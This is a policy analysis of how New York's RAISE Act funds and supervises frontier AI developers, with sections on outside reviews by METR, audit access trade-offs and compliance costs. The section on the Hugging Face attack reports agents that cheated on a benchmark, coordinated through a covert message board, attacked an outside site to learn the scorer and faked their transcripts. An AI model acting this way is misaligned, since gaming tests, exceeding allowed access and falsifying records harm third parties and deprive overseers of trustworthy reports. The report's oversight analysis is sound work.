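| Document | Who sends it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement (registration) | Large frontier developers | Every two years, and after any material change |
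| Summary of risk assessments for internal use of models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |

The disclosure statement names the company, its main owners and three people the office can contact. The office will publish a list of registered companies, which should show how many large frontier developers operate in New York.

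The 72 hours start when a developer concludes that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. If lives are at immediate risk, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The attacks by AI models on other organisations' systems in 2026 might not have counted either, unless they caused injury or catastrophic harm, or a model deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

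The office can make rules to carry out the Act, and could probably use this power to ask for reports on lesser incidents. It could also make developers send it their safety frameworks, which the Act only requires them to publish. The Act gives the office no express power to enter a developer's premises, read its internal records or test its models. An Illinois auditor will therefore be able to see more than the New York officials, at least at first.

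The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a company breaks its own framework. These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer must also report incidents but faces no fine under this section if it hides one.

The office can pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, so New York already has much of the legal authority it would need to share them with California or Illinois. From 2028 it must also publish a yearly report with anonymised incident information. There are so few developers that readers may often be able to guess which company was involved.

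### The office and the university centre

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) belongs to the Department of Financial Services, New York's supervisor of banks and insurers. Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT in January 2026 as a central authority for digital safety in general, according to the Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026), so frontier AI is only part of its work.

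DIGIT's first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. He became deputy director for the RAISE Act in September. Department staff with cybersecurity and AI experience were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to join within weeks or months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

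The governor asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT in 2026–27 and the legislature approved $10.4 million, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. The report doesn't separate the cost of the RAISE Act from that of DIGIT's other work. If half the approved money went to the Act and each employee cost $250,000 with overheads, that half would pay for about 21 people, roughly the number the New York Fed has used to supervise one large bank.

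In November the state opened an online portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by January 1, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The state also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The centre launched with $55 million in donations and capital. Spangler (2026) reported in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* that $30 million came from Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, and other donors.

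About 80 researchers will contribute to the centre, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. According to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026), the interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, and the centre will use computers belonging to Empire AI, a consortium of universities with public and private funding.

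The centre gives a small office access to specialists it could not hire on its own, and the $55 million doesn't come from the charge on developers. But the centre can study only what companies make public, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out. Its researchers could criticise a vague framework or test a released model, but they couldn't check whether staff had followed the framework or examine a model that a developer uses only internally.

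### What the Act says about the bill

Section 1428(4) lets the department charge large frontier developers for the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. It sets no upper limit, whereas both the US nuclear fee and the EU platform fee have one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share.

The department must separate the cost of the RAISE Act from the rest of DIGIT's budget. For example, if an employee spends two days a week on other online safety work, developers should pay for only the remaining three days. Indirect costs, such as rent and the salaries of senior managers, will be harder to divide.

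The department doesn't appear to have published a rule defining the shares. In late November, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advised developers to prepare for the charge but gave no formula. The first bills could be contentious if they arrive before companies have had a chance to comment on the method.

The department told legislators that it receives nothing from the state's general fund and is funded entirely by charges to the firms it regulates, according to testimony published by the New York State Assembly. Its charge on virtual currency firms, which hold or trade assets such as bitcoin, is the most recent precedent described here. The department began licensing these firms in 2015 but could not charge them for supervision until legislators changed the law in 2022. It adopted a method for setting the charge in April 2023 and said the money would let it keep adding skilled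 staff, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services.

### The method for virtual currency firms

Each firm's charge has two parts, one that rises with size and one that is the same for everyone:

charge = hourly rate × the firm's supervisory hours + (total cost − all hourly charges) / number of firms.

The hourly rate covers staff pay and some overheads. A firm's "supervisory hours" are its share of the hours the department spends on the continuing supervision of all the firms, not the hours officials spend on that firm. The department divides half of the total according to how much currency each firm holds for customers and half according to how many transactions each carries out in New York.

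For each measure, the department sorts firms into small, medium and large. According to the regulation in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*, the small firms together are assigned 5% of all the hours, the medium firms 15% and the large firms 30%. Firms in each group split its hours equally. These shares total 50% per measure, so the two measures together account for all the hours.

Firms pay quarterly instalments based on estimates, with a correction at the end of the year, according to Mondaq. The correction would be useful for a new AI office, because a developer would soon get back what it had overpaid if the office hired more slowly than planned.

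### Three ways to divide $10 million

In this example, whose figures are all invented, the office costs $10 million a year and supervises five developers, A to E, with total revenue of $100 billion. For the two-part method, the example also assumes that hourly charges account for $6 million, and that A and B are large on both measures of size, C is medium, and D and E are small.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Two-part method |
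|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $2.0 million | $6.0 million | $2.6 million |
| B | $25 billion | $2.0 million | $2.5 million | $2.6 million |
| C | $10 billion | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $2.6 million |
| D | $4 billion | $2.0 million | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |
| E | $1 billion | $2.0 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |

Equal shares are simple and hard to manipulate. They suit A best and E worst, since E pays 0.2% of its revenue and A about 0.003%. A sixth developer that had just passed $500 million in revenue would go from paying nothing to paying $1.67 million. That gives a company a small reason to stay under the limit, though few would give up growth to avoid the fee. Developers could also save money by merging. If D and E merged, they would pay $2.5 million together instead of $4 million, and the other three would each pay $500,000 more.

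Splitting the office's cost by revenue protects small developers, and the newcomer would owe only about $50,000. Loss-making companies would still pay, unlike under the EU's profit-based cap. But A would pay $600,000 of every extra $1 million the office spent, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for a small budget. E would pay only $10,000 of that $1 million and might welcome closer supervision of everyone.

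The department would also have to decide whose revenue counts. The Act includes affiliates when it defines a large frontier developer but doesn't say whether to include them when dividing the costs. If D belonged to a group with total revenue of $400 billion, mostly from advertising, counting the whole group would raise D's share from $400,000 to about $8.1 million. Counting only revenue from AI would be fairer, but companies would have to separate it from their other revenue and could do so in ways that lower their bills.

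In this example, C pays more under the two-part method than under either of the other methods, even though the two-part method looks like a compromise. The two large developers split 60% of the hours, while C, the only medium one, covers 30% alone. C therefore pays as much as A, which is six times its size.

C could lower its bill by growing. If it moved into the large group, it would split the large firms' hours with A and B. The medium group would then be empty, so the cost of its hours would move into the part that everyone shares equally. C's bill would fall from $2.6 million to $2.36 million, while D and E would each pay $1.46 million instead of $1.1 million, despite not changing themselves. Groups cause fewer problems when each contains many firms. For five developers, the department would do better to let the first part rise smoothly with size.

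The second part doesn't have to be equal either. For banks, the department splits the remainder in proportion to total assets, according to Justia. If it split the developers' remaining $4 million in proportion to revenue and left the first part unchanged, A would pay $4.2 million, C $2.2 million and E $340,000.

Cabral, Weed and Castañeda (2023), in *NYDFS' Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity*, object that the virtual currency charge treats size as a measure of complexity. They also argue that firms can't predict their bills, because officials decide how much overhead to include. The first objection is stronger for AI, since a company with modest sales can train a model that takes months to assess. Predictable bills should be easier to provide, at least if the department publishes its budget and a worked example before the year begins.

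### Charging one company for its own investigation

None of the three methods gives a developer much reason to be easy to supervise. If C's poor record-keeping caused $1 million of extra work, C would pay $200,000 of it under equal shares and $100,000 under shares by revenue, and its competitors would pay the rest.

The virtual currency rule addresses this by letting the department bill a firm for the full cost of any examination or investigation that concerns only that firm, including outside experts. The NRC's hourly charges to nuclear plants work similarly. But it is doubtful that the RAISE Act's "pro rata shares" would allow a separate bill. The virtual currency law is looser and lets the superintendent, who runs the department, set whatever proportions seem "just and reasonable", according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

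Billing developers separately for investigations could also discourage them from reporting incidents candidly. New York will depend on developers to report their own incidents, and one that expected each report to cost it $1 million might interpret the definition of an incident even more narrowly. Legislators could avoid this by allowing a separate charge only when the investigation finds a violation, and paying for ordinary follow-up from the common charge.

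### Does the office depend on the companies that pay?

In Illinois, an auditor who reports a serious failing risks losing the client. A New York official doesn't run that risk, because the developer owes its share whatever the office concludes and can't choose another supervisor. The legislature sets the office's budget, so its funding doesn't depend on how lenient or harsh its reports are.

The charge does not prevent other kinds of influence, such as an official's hope of a job at a developer. A company can also still try to avoid paying, for example by withdrawing from New York. But the Act covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, so the company would have to give up its customers there, which few would do to save a few million dollars.

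A lawsuit is more likely. Meta and TikTok won their cases against the EU's fee on a point of procedure. New York could reduce this risk by setting out the whole method in a formal rule, which the Act allows. The penalties for refusing to pay are weak. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty equal to the unpaid charge, and it can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register. The bar on operating without paying would be a much stronger threat, but a state spokesperson declined to tell reporters how officials would enforce the registration requirement.

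The damage a dispute could do depends on how the department divides the cost. The largest payer would provide 20% of the budget under equal shares, 26% under the two-part method and 60% under shares by revenue. Under shares by revenue, the office would have $4 million of its $10 million budget if A withheld its share during a lawsuit, and B's bill would rise from $2.5 million to $6.25 million if A left New York. The department has about $506 million for its own operations in 2026–27 and could perhaps cover a temporary gap, but banks and insurers would have grounds to object to paying to supervise AI developers.

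Politics probably threatens the office's funding more than any single developer does. State legislators approved only half of what the governor requested for DIGIT. The White House opposes what it calls a patchwork of state laws, and President Trump's order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. If a court blocked the Act, all the developers could stop paying at once. A reserve covering six months of costs, built from the first few years' charges, would at least give the state time to find other money before dismissing specialists who would be hard to replace.

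## What outside reviewers of AI companies have been able to examine

New York's research centre will work from public material, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. Some private reviewers have already seen developers' internal records, by invitation and on terms they negotiated with each company. The fullest published reviews come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although it accepts free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

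The table compares two of these reviews, an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face and an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. The figures come mainly from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| | Hugging Face attack | Pace of progress at Anthropic |
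|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Time | Six days on site | Eleven weeks |
| Employees interviewed | Nine | About fifteen |
| Main evidence | 1,300 agent transcripts, 70,000 messages and files | Test scores, training compute, headcount, staff use of AI |
| What the company could redact | Any non-public information | Any non-public information |
| Effect of redactions | Little, according to METR | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

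The Anthropic review took about 140 working days, while the three researchers spent no more than 18 between them at OpenAI's offices.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Mistakes in the benchmark made some tasks impossible, and the agents assigned those tasks looked for a way to cheat. In doing so, they found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages.

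About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents also found a way to fake their transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part;
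- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- how they worked together;
- whether the benchmark contributed to their behaviour.

OpenAI asked for the last question and chose the period, June 26 to July 13. The agreement did not cover agents' use of similar message boards in training since May, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them. Nor did it cover how training had produced the behaviour, which is probably what another developer would most want to know.

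The reviewers couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that in a thorough inquiry, reviewers must be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In this case METR got the interviews and the transcripts. It could reconstruct what the agents had done, but it couldn't test whether the model would do it again.

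For the first two visits, OpenAI, the company under review, made a risk-based selection of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in this selection, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. On that visit the reviewers learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a joint project, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, the report would probably have included this mistake.

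To check whether the new set was complete, they then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though they could read only a little over 90% of it because parts of the transcripts were missing. A sample of 100 is just large enough to support the first claim, since even tracing every message would have let the reviewers be 95% confident only that the true share was at least 97%. A supervisor of AI companies could use the same method to test whether a developer's list of records is complete, if it has a second source to compare with the list.

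The search covered only agents that had used the board, so the transcripts can't show how many of the others cheated alone. Estimates from smaller samples within the set are also rough. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine (30%) had received work directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent, but the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 49%.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the reviewers had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the reviewers didn't notice for some time. The agents found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts but missed several cases that the reviewers knew about, so the true share is probably higher. At least 122 of the transcripts came from GPT-5.6 Sol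 itself, so for those the model was analyzing its own output.

### Anthropic's risk reports and the pace of its research

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on the risks of automating AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used its models. METR objected to the number of people surveyed and the way Anthropic framed the questions, and noted that people tend to answer such surveys inaccurately. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them.

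In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published sentence wasn't necessarily false, but it made the evidence sound more reassuring than it was. An Illinois auditor with the unredacted report could notice a gap like this, but officials who saw only a redacted version might not.

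In its own study in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based on an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The range is presumably wide in part because one developer trains few models a year, so each has a large effect on the result.

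The reviewers could see scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, including three that finished training between July and October. Outsiders with only the released models would have known much less about recent progress. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but this guess is much less certain than the increase in scores.

Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure came from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack. It deserves little weight, for much the same reasons METR gave when it criticised Anthropic's survey, and because enthusiastic users may have been more likely to answer.

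Before either inquiry, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, including the danger that agents might run outside the company's control. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot is the closest AI equivalent so far to the reviews in which bank supervisors compare many firms. But developers took part voluntarily, and a company with poor controls would have had good reason to stay out.

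### Who decides what the public learns

OpenAI let the reviewers publish only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the remaining quotations for the public. The limit removed some detail but left the argument largely intact.

Anthropic redacted much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly how much is missing but can't check the reasoning. This matters because some of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed on some points.

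Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish's explanation that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but a much weaker one against showing them to a supervisor who must keep them confidential.

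METR also acknowledged in the Hugging Face report that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. A reviewer that takes no fee from a developer can therefore still be under pressure, because it needs to be invited back.

In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. Evaluators objected that this information can be essential for judging a model's risks. A follow-up in NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt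 publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have access much like that of employees. NDTV describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
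| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much like the second level |

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and its redactions must be narrowly defined. The November study began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so no comparable result has yet been published under the new terms.

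The first level of outside review is weaker. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could refuse to let it publish the review, so the public might never learn of any criticisms. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

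Placing six reviewers at each of five developers would take only 30 people, but the developers would still choose them. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the letter also suggested admitting several groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. With several groups admitted, a developer would gain less by excluding a critical one.

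Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. This would end direct payments from developers to evaluators, but it wouldn't have removed the pressure METR described, which came from the need for access rather than money.

### Employees who talk to reviewers

Reviewers also depend on employees, who can explain what a set of records leaves out. METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers, who helped it understand how the company had put together the transcripts.

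In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave, and only verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job, and believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni reported being faulted for speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking company secrets.

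OpenAI, by contrast, said its investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the three described in their letter, but didn't say what it was. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to having them work inside the company.

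The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A developer has to be able to punish someone who gives away secrets, and it may have good reasons not to discuss an individual case. But whoever is right, the dismissals could make interviews less useful, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak is supposed to have done wrong can't tell which answers to METR are safe and may decide to say as little as possible.

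A written agreement could reduce this problem by listing the subjects staff may discuss with a reviewer and ruling out punishment for honest answers on those subjects. Private interviews, which METR has proposed, would also help, because even a silent manager in the room can inhibit people. Officials with legal power to question staff would still be in a stronger position, because employees could point to a duty to answer.

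### When more queries can replace more access

Developers and reviewers mostly argue about access to models and records. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that a reviewer also needs enough test questions and enough computing capacity to analyse the answers. They tested how far access, test questions and computing capacity can substitute for one another.

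Their simulated auditor was a small neural network, which they trained on examples with known answers and then tested on new ones. They varied three things:

- access: at first the auditor saw only a model's final answer, then also the numerical scores behind it, then the model's internal layers, beginning with the one nearest the output;
- data: the number of queries the auditor could make;
- computing capacity: the number of parameters in the auditor's network.

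They combined these in many ways and kept the best result for each combination. Combinations that give equally good results lie on a curve, and its slope shows how much of one input can replace another without changing the result. For example, suppose an auditor who sees only final answers needs 80 queries to reach a given accuracy, while one who also sees an internal layer needs 60. The company could keep that layer secret and allow 20 more queries instead.

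| Task | Models examined | Queries | Auditor's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 |
| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 |

A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as loans to approve and loans to refuse. In the first task, the auditor estimates

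gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

More queries and a larger auditor improved the estimate more than deeper access did. Queries probably matter because they reduce sampling error. If the auditor split n queries equally between the groups and just compared the shares of yes answers, the standard error could be as large as 1/√n, which is 50 percentage points with 4 queries and 10 with 100. An auditor with access to the model's internals would still need to average over many cases.

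In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, perhaps to hide discrimination. Access to the model's internals was decisive in detecting this, and the early layers, those nearest the input, helped most. A swapped answer can look normal by itself, but an early layer probably retains more information about the input that produced it, so the auditor can see that this input doesn't match the query.

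The auditor needed access to one internal layer to detect lies by language models, and further layers added little. More data and computing capacity helped modestly. When Goyal and colleagues tested the auditor on kinds of lies that were not in its training data, more computing capacity still helped, but deeper access sometimes didn't. This result may be the most relevant to supervision, because officials can't know in advance how a new model will mislead people.

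These experiments were small. The classifiers in the first set each had five inputs and learned from artificial data, and even the largest language model, with 72 billion parameters, was an open model rather than a leading commercial product. The researchers also trained the auditor using known answers, whereas a real auditor has no large collection of frontier models already labelled honest or dishonest. Another auditing method might do better with the same resources, so the results show what is at least achievable but don't provide an exchange rate that a supervisor could write into a regulation.

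The Hugging Face inquiry suggests one limit to such exchanges. OpenAI raised the reviewers' text-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. This helped them analyse many more transcripts than three people could have read, but only querying the missing model could have shown how it behaves in situations it hadn't yet encountered. The experiments also didn't vary documents, logs or interviews, which were most of what METR used at both companies.

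### How much confidence a review can give

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far to trust an audit. Level 1 was the best practice when they wrote in January 2026, and they recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. Level 2, the near-term goal Brundage and colleagues set for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at how the company manages risk. At Levels 3 and 4, auditors would test still more of what the company says.

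The Hugging Face inquiry probably belongs near Level 1. The reviewers checked OpenAI's data where they could, but the company set the dates and supplied all the transcripts. Access in the Anthropic study was closer to Level 2, but the study covered only one subject. It took about half a year of one person's time, so an audit that also covered security, testing and release decisions would take much more. The six METR employees now working at Anthropic may get closer to Level 2 if they can follow all these subjects.

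An audit may also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep examinations with automatic monitoring and new reviews after a release or a serious incident. Staff who remain inside a developer are better placed to do this than a team that has to negotiate access each time. Brundage and colleagues also call for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. When a report is heavily redacted, that body could check the evidence behind it on the public's behalf.

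Ajeya Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, doubts that the field is ready for much of this. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Reviewers therefore have to decide what counts as evidence of whether a model is safe, and when the company removes that evidence from the report, other experts can't tell whether they decided well.

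## What safety documentation costs different developers

An outside reviewer can check only the records that a developer keeps, and keeping them costs money. Staff have to write the documents, run the tests that the documents report, and answer officials' questions. In Illinois, developers will also have to pay auditors. Most published estimates cover only some of these costs, which is one reason they differ widely.

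A developer's yearly cost is roughly

cost = framework + releases × (report + tests) + replies to officials + audit.

The framework covers all of a company's models, so staff write it once and update it each year. Each new model needs its own reports and tests. Supervisory charges, such as New York's, add to these costs.

Developers partly control this cost. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law prescribes particular tests. A company therefore has to pay only for the testing it promises in its framework, and it can promise little.

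### Hours of paperwork

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart, a policy analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several leading language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

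The bill has changed a great deal since June 2025, when it required regular outside audits and covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. The final Act doesn't require audits, but it does require registration and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. An estimate in hours also leaves out auditors' fees and the cost of computing. Rinehart read the wide range as evidence that the law's cost was unpredictable. The range may equally show that a language model can't be used to determine from a bill how much of the work a company already does.

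Rinehart had tried the same method on rules that already had official estimates. The table gives hours per firm in the first year, with the earlier figures from Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

| Rule | Official estimate | Language models' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules: risk assessments | 120 | 90–580 |
| California privacy rules: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–730 |
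| Proposed federal rule: quarterly reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280–1,140 |
| New York's RAISE bill, June 2025 | — | 1,070–2,810 |

Rinehart concluded that officials may systematically underestimate costs. The first-year figures are weak evidence for this, because each official estimate is within the language models' range. The gap is clearer in later years, when the official estimate for California's risk assessments drops to between 18 and 36 hours a year, compared with the language models' 40 to 240.

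The federal figure of 333 hours per company is the lowest that the government's estimate allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year, and expected there to be between zero and 15 of them. Rinehart divided the total by 15. With five companies, the figure would be 1,000 hours each, close to the highest of the language models' estimates.

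Industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, though they stood to benefit from a higher estimate. Official estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal estimates by Congress's audit office, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

At $100 an hour, the highest estimate for the RAISE bill comes to $281,000. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $281,000 every two minutes, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Its operating loss of $567 million is a better measure of how the business was doing,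 and was still about 2,000 times the RAISE estimate.

The hourly rate is an assumption. California's economists used $42.67 for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers, but people who can assess biological risks probably cost more. At $250 an hour, the total cost would be $702,500, or 0.14% of $500 million.

Paperwork can also grow enough to cause long delays. US agencies must write an environmental impact statement before major projects, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 estimate that the average statement took 1,675 days. For a company that releases a model every few months, even a tenth of that wait, about five and a half months, would matter far more than the cost of writing. The state AI laws don't cause this kind of delay for now, because a developer can release a model without waiting for officials to approve its report.

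### What the tests cost

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, estimated the costs of testing and documentation separately in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The estimate covers only work that a developer would not otherwise have done. The analysis predates the Code of Practice and assessed a European Parliament draft of the AI Act that was stricter on general-purpose models than the alternatives then under discussion.

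| Operations used in training | Internal tests | Outside tests | Documents and quality management | Total as share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €362,500 | €101,162 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | about €483,000 | €137,948 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,042 | €410,201 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The estimate assumes that internal tests of the smallest model require five extra people for three months at San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in training computation adds a third to the testing time. Documents and quality management cost the same €360,000 for every model. Most of that is for the quality management system, the company's arrangements for ensuring that staff follow the rules. The technical documentation accounts for only €20,000 to €30,000.

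The percentages fall so steeply mainly because the investment grows about 33-fold between the smallest model and the largest (from €61 million to €2 billion), while the compliance cost grows only 1.7-fold.

They also depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips and other hardware, reasoning that leading developers usually have to buy their own. But a company can use the same chips to train its next model or to serve customers. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. Measured against €100 million instead of €2 billion, the compliance cost of about €1.4 million would be 1.4%, twenty times the published share. That is still small, but too large to call the cost "negligible", as The Future Society does.

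The figure for outside tests may also be too low. METR's investigation of a single incident at OpenAI used about $400,000 in model credits alone, roughly what The Future Society budgets for a complete outside evaluation of a 10^26 model. The Future Society assumed that a mature market would make evaluations routine, like product inspections, which has not happened yet.

Because testing recurs, the number of releases can affect a developer's testing costs more than the size of the company. By these estimates, internal and outside tests of a 10^26 model cost about €1.05 million in total, so a developer that releases six such models a year would pay €6.3 million, compared with €1.05 million for a developer that releases one. The Code's rules on reusing an earlier assessment could reduce the €6.3 million considerably if some of the six are smaller versions of a model the company has already tested.

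### Auditors and officials

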